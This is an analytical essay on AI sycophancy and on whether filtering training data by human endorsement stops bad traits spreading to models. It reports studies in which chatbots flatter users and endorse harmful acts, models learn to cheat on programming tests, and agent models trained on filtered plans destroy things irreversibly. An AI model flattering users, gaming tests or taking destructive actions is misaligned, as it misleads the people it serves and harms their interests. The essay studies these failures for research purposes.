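That figure seems to be an average of three results in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39 per cent. On 2,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases where the commenters had not. On statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

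The human rate for the forum posts is zero only because the researchers chose posts that the crowd had already condemned, so any disagreement with the crowd counted as sycophancy. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models could only answer that the poster was or wasn't at fault. A model that answered at random would also have sided with about half the posters. To show that the models lean towards the user, one would also need their answers to posts that the crowd approved of.

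The requests for advice don't have this problem, but the endorsement rate excludes replies that took no clear position, leaving only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies. The 48-point gap is still very large, but it covers only replies in which the model took a side.

### What approval does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four forum disputes where the crowd had blamed the poster, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

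The table gives the estimated difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people who got approval and those who got disapproval. In the experiment shown in the middle column, the researchers also varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
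|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval from a chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated approving responses higher and trusted the chatbot more. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their judgement of themselves just as much.

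The effect on self-judgement matters for an endorsement filter even if the developer never uses thumbs-up ratings. In the live chat, approval raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008) found a gap of 1.4 points, also on a seven-point scale, between selfish people's ratings of themselves and onlookers' ratings. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ. But if Dana talks to an approving chatbot before she fills in an endorsement form, her answers may partly reflect the chatbot's opinion.

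Nobody in the live chat knew who had been at fault. According to the earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user described. Some participants who became less sure of themselves had probably behaved well. So this experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict sways people and that they prefer a favourable one, but it can't show that approval made their judgement less accurate.

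It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from approval and how much from criticism, because the comparison was with an openly disapproving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, but note that participants often read neutral replies as approval, which would make such a condition hard to create.

### Three weeks of agreement

A later project, which included two of the same researchers, did use a neutral chatbot (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). A second AI step removed any approving language from its replies. In one study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

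This result suggests that criticism may explain much of the earlier effects. However, blaming the other person is not the same as feeling in the right, and the study didn't measure willingness to apologise. If people take neutral replies as approval, the two chatbots may also have differed less than the researchers intended.

Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version, mostly about something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering. People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the others. They also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice.

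By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The shift in whom people consult may be the more serious effect for an endorsement filter. A friend might have told Dana about Ravi's evenings, and she would then have taken them into account when judging the split.

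However, three weeks of agreement did not measurably inflate people's opinion of themselves. The sycophantic group rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did, and they were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. Constant approval may affect how people judge a particular dispute more than how they see their own character, or three weeks may be too short to tell.

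In another of the studies, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

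In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

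Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision. The experts weren't discussing their own problems in the test conversations, which may have made the fault easier to notice, though they didn't identify it as sycophancy.

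This is the clearest real case in which approval from people with a stake contributed to worse behaviour in a widely used AI. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal.

### Sycophancy before preference training

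Preference training may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than these accounts suggest. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image.

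Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test of protecting users' self-image, for example, the model Tülu 3 scored 47.5 per cent before fine-tuning, 74.5 per cent after it and 73.7 per cent after preference training.

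The raters' preferences favoured sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that, in all three model families, the replies raters chose were closer on average to the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the replies they rejected. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the datasets that matched this representation most strongly were all fine-tuning datasets.

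These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger models that had been through preference training, so sycophancy could have begun with people's ratings of those models and passed to the tested models through imitation. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this because the larger models' training data are secret. The three models they tested are also small, and none of them learned from thumbs-up ratings by hundreds of millions of users.

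An endorsement filter also trains a model to imitate selected examples. If those examples are sycophantic, a developer can't avoid sycophancy just by leaving out preference training. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic. If most of the sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training, that penalty would leave most of it in place.

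### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected replies from both the consumer apps and the interfaces that software developers use.

One measure avoids the problem with posts that a crowd has already condemned. Researchers gave each model 1,000 forum disputes twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared the narrator both times. A model answering at random would do so 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek did so in 82.3 per cent of disputes through the developers' interface and 43.0 per cent in its app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in its app than through the developers' interface.

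The models could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't to blame, so clearing both people could mean that nobody was at fault. Even so, these rates are hard to explain unless the models often side with the narrator. An endorsement filter that used such a model to rate acts from people's own descriptions would tend to approve of both sides of the same quarrel.

Klem and Peters also scored replies for validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of events. Across all four measures, ChatGPT's replies were sycophantic 81.6 per cent of the time in the app and 63.6 per cent through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, but DeepSeek was less so. These rates show that sycophancy was still common, but not whether it has risen or fallen since 2025. They can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rate, because validating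 someone's feelings doesn't always mean approving of what they did.

### Rating a reply and endorsing an act

Dana can give a reply a thumbs-up without thinking that an AI should learn to divide money as she did. She may like the reply because it was kind, quick or easy to read, or she may enjoy the reassurance while suspecting that she took too much. The people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot without finding its advice more useful may have felt similarly. If so, ratings of replies would overstate how many people endorse what they did.

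Ratings could also understate how much people endorse their own conduct. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people see some parts of sycophancy, such as excitement, as positive, obsequiousness as negative, and uncritical agreement as neither good nor bad in itself. Someone who fully endorses her own conduct might therefore give a fawning reply a thumbs-down.

Training on thumbs-up ratings would teach a model to tell people that splits like Dana's are fair, while training with an endorsement filter would teach it to make such splits itself.

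The experiments also provide little evidence about crude vices. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked participants about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. People can easily find excuses for acts like these. The models did endorse many statements about deception and forgery, but no users rated those replies. Tom might distrust a chatbot that told him his lie about the bonus was fine, or he might be more grateful for it than Dana would be. To find out, researchers could ask people whether they stand by something they did, and then ask them to choose between an approving and a critical reply.

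## Machine-learning experiments on training with disapproved examples removed

An endorsement filter removes disapproved acts from the training data, but a developer wants to get rid of the greed or dishonesty behind them. If the filter deletes Tom's lie about the bonus but keeps his other e-mails, a model might still learn some of his dishonesty from those.

Researchers have tested this with AI models in place of people. They give one model, called the teacher, a bad trait and have it produce examples. Then they delete the examples that display the trait and train a second model, the student, on the rest. A rule or another model does the filtering, so the teacher doesn't judge its own examples. These filters are usually stricter than self-endorsement, so a trait that gets past them would probably get past self-endorsement too.

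### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known result in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved wolves and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything else, trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one set-up, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent for the model without this training.

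The effect is fragile. The student reached 50.4 per cent only when the same standard instruction opened its conversations in training and in the test. Without the instruction in the test, it reached 12.9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that fewer than a fifth of 25 attempts produced a measurable preference. Cloud and colleagues got stronger and more consistent results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

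Subliminal learning is also strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model (*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Dana shares no base model with an AI, so her traits are unlikely to reach one this way. The risk is greater if a developer has a chatbot rewrite everyone's accounts in a uniform style and then trains a related model on them. The new model could pick up traits of the chatbot that none of the contributors had.

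### Harmful traits that survived a filter

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more serious traits than a preference for wolves. They trained teachers to respond harmfully to one kind of request, such as for medical advice, and then had them answer ordinary questions on many subjects. Another model graded the answers and removed the harmful ones. The researchers then trained students, which started from the same original model as the teachers, on the remaining answers.

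For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, harmful but coherent answers made up 6.7 per cent of the original model's answers, 83.3 per cent of the teachers' and 57.6 per cent of the students'. The figure was only 25.6 per cent for students that learned from the teachers' solutions to maths problems instead, although they saw about six times as many examples.

The difference may have arisen because the grader missed mildly bad advice, which is harder to hide in a maths solution. If so, part of the 57.6 per cent came from bad examples that looked acceptable, much as Dana's split does. But even the maths solutions, which probably contained little bad advice, raised the rate well above 6.7 per cent.

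In another version, the students wrote the answers themselves, and the teacher only scored each word by how likely it would have been to write that word. The researchers removed the harmful answers, 15 to 20 per cent of the total, before the students could learn from them. The students still became as harmful as they did without the filter. This version is closer to learning from approval, because the teacher provided only scores. However, a score for every word reveals far more about the teacher than a yes or no to a whole act would.

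In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) study models that choose actions rather than give advice, which is closer to the imitation of conduct. They trained a teacher model on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. Then they had it plan 400 safe tasks, such as listing files, and discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". The filter left 64, 245 and 127 plans in three runs.

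The students learned only from those plans. The researchers then gave them 100 tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where deleting something was possible but not necessary. The students chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the untrained model. In a simulation that carried out the commands, 33.9 per cent of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4 per cent of the untrained model's.

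The average of 35.5 per cent covers training runs that ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent, so the researchers could have learned little from a single run. Some of the increase came from training on short plans in general, whatever the teacher's habits. A control group of students learned from a teacher that had practised reversible actions instead. Dang and colleagues report that the general effect vanished once the models could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher's own habit remained. The habit also passed between models of different sizes, raising the rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, so this transfer doesn't seem to require an identical starting model.

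Dang and colleagues add that a filter can create a pattern in the data that nobody will find by checking examples one at a time. An endorsement filter might do this too. If people mainly approve of acts they can explain, the approved acts will come with more explanations than the average act, and a model trained on them may learn to justify whatever it does.

### Honest results with suspicious reasoning

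Even a filter that judges every result correctly can keep examples of the reasoning that leads to wrongdoing. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved programming problems that came with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating, by writing in a special answer for that case. Researchers call this reward hacking because it earns a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

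The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They collected ten attempts at each problem, kept only ones that an automatic judge had classed as honest, and removed two or three cheats it had missed. They trained the model on the remaining 146 attempts with the instruction to pass the tests deleted. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before.

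The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of the honest examples contained reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent contained a stated intention to pass them. Training reinforced this focus on the tests along with the honest result. The researchers did not train a model on the programs alone, which would have tested this explanation directly, and they confirmed the effect only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

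With the instruction left in place, training on the same honest examples made the model cheat less. Two newer models that already cheated a lot also improved after training on examples with the instruction removed, though less than when it was left in. Ordinary filtering therefore worked here, but went wrong when the examples omitted the instruction that had prompted the reasoning.

Records of human conduct often leave out the reasoning behind it. But suppose Dana writes a note arguing that she deserves 650 euros of a shared bonus, then changes her mind and splits the bonus evenly. She and any outsider would endorse the even split, but the note would enter the training data with it. A developer could keep the acts and drop the reasoning, but that would also remove people's good reasons.

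### When some wrongs remain

Filtered data will still contain some wrongs, and a model may apply them more widely than the people who committed them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow set of bad examples could behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. As Askin and colleagues describe it, a model trained only to write insecure computer code can go on to endorse extremist politics and misogyny. The spread is broad but uneven, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

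Askin and colleagues studied this unevenness by training models on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). The bad behaviour spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. It was also more common when a question allowed a plausible bad answer, as a question about a risky investment does. If human data work the same way, a model trained on splits like Dana's might also divide credit or holiday shifts unfairly, particularly when it is unclear who deserves what.

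But those models learned only from harmful answers, while most of what people endorse is decent. Good examples seem to counteract bad ones. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers, the harmful behaviour fell close to zero for almost any subject and task the answers covered. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that training on only the worst 10 to 20 per cent of a mixed data set can make a model more "evil" than training on all of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 acts, about a fifth of what people endorsed was vice. These experiments don't show whether that share is enough to cause harmful behaviour more widely, or whether a model would generalise from acts that most people find excusable as it does from dangerous medical advice.

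### Filters that worked

*Concept Influence* also provides evidence that filtering can work. Its method estimates how much each training example contributed to a trait in the finished model. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every data set tested. Simpler methods, which compare an example with the model's internal representation of the trait, sometimes failed on subjects far from those used in the test.

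Such a filter selects examples by their effect on the model, whether or not anyone approves of them. A developer could use it to look for endorsed acts that make a model more selfish, then have someone review them again. It might pick out Dana's split if the developer had a test in which taking 650 euros counted as selfish.

Filters also work well against specific wording. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a student model that learned from explanations containing a phrase about the known correct diagnosis. The student used the phrase in about 34 per cent of its cases, although nobody had given it the diagnosis. A second student, trained after the researchers had filtered out nearly every instance of the phrase, didn't use it. Self-serving bias has no telltale phrase that a developer could search for.

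Removing examples has worked best for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Their stricter filter deleted 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The resulting models scored much lower on questions about the subject but about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. Further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material restored little of the knowledge. The models could still use the information if someone included it in a prompt.

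O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data would work for tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two other studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that the difference arises because knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude without precise knowledge. If they are right, their own success is little evidence of whether endorsement filters would work, because a model needs no special facts to give Dana more than her share.

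*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found little benefit from filtering when the aim was to change how a model tends to behave. Its main method was to add artificial text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. Filtering out existing discussions of AI as well brought only marginal gains, which largely disappeared after later training. This suggests that finding or writing examples of people behaving well under temptation may help more than using an endorsement filter to delete another few per cent of bad ones.

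### Keeping the bad examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added bad examples to the training data. They pretrained small language models, some on ordinary web text alone and others on mixtures that included posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

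| Correction after pretraining | Web text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on an AI model's ratings of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The models trained on 4chan text were more toxic than the others at first but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues explain this by showing that those models represented toxicity more distinctly, so a correction could target it without disturbing much else. The benefit shrank when more than about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

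Li and colleagues did not label the toxic posts. For comparison, they tested an earlier method that marks every text as toxic or non-toxic during pretraining and then asks the model for non-toxic text. Labelling helped a great deal on the test in the table, where this method scored 19.0, but hardly at all on the other test, where it scored 30.1 and the uncorrected web-text model scored 31.2.

In the selection model, one reason to keep disowned acts was that they show what people condemn. Li and colleagues' results add another, that a model may be easier to correct if its training included clear examples of the fault. But to find the pattern to steer away from, they needed texts that people had already labelled toxic or non-toxic. Someone would likewise have to recognise Dana's split as unfair before a developer could steer a model away from it. Keeping the split in the training data gives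 people more time to recognise that it is unfair, for instance after Ravi produces the time sheets.

### Testing the filter on people's own acts

None of these experiments trained a model on human acts that the people who did them had endorsed. To test that directly, researchers could pay pairs of people to do a task on a computer that records how much each does. One person in each pair would learn the size of a shared bonus, tell the other, and divide it. That person could take too much after equal work, as Dana did, or lie about the total, as Tom did. Researchers could detect both from the records.

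The next day, each divider would see the record and say whether they endorsed what they had done. They would get the same pay either way and wouldn't have to give reasons until they had answered. Outsiders would judge the same acts from the same records. The researchers would then train separate copies of one model on all the acts, the acts the dividers endorsed, and the acts the outsiders approved.

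Experimenters should also train another copy of the model on a random selection of the same size as the self-endorsed set, because removing data can itself change a model. In one comparison in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), deleting half of the training data at random led to more misalignment than deleting nothing.

The table shows what each model would do if it copied its data exactly. It uses the invented endorsement rates from earlier, and assumes that 70 per cent of people take more than half after equal work and 10 per cent lie about the total.

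| Training data | Takes more than half after equal work | Lies about the total |
|---|---|---|
| All acts | 70% | 10% |
| Random selection | 70% | 10% |
| Self-endorsed acts | 66% | 0.6% |
| Acts approved by an outsider | 44% | 0.2% |

Once these figures are recalculated with the real endorsement rates, the most interesting results would be departures from them. If the model trained on self-endorsed acts lied much more often than people did in its training data, the filter would have failed to remove some of the dishonesty. If it took more than half much less often than they did, it would have generalised from the decent acts that appeared alongside the unfair ones. The researchers should also test the models on new problems, such as sharing credit for a report. They should ask the models to judge other people's splits too, because a model might divide money fairly and still tell Dana that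 her 650 euros were fine.

A second comparison would adapt subliminal-learning experiments to data from people. The researchers would train two models only on fair and honest acts. One model's examples would come from people who had excused a selfish act elsewhere in the experiment, and the other's from people who had not. If the first model turned out more selfish, the filter would have to screen contributors as well as acts.

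The researchers would need about 2,100 test decisions from each model to distinguish 70 from 66 per cent reliably, but only about 50 to distinguish 70 from 44 per cent. Test decisions are easy to collect. Variation between training runs is a bigger problem, so the researchers would have to train each version several times. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent between runs.

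The starting model also matters, because a finished chatbot has already had extensive training in fairness and honesty and might split every bonus evenly whatever the new data contained. A model without that training would show the filter's effect more clearly, though developers would also want to know how the filter affects the chatbots they sell.
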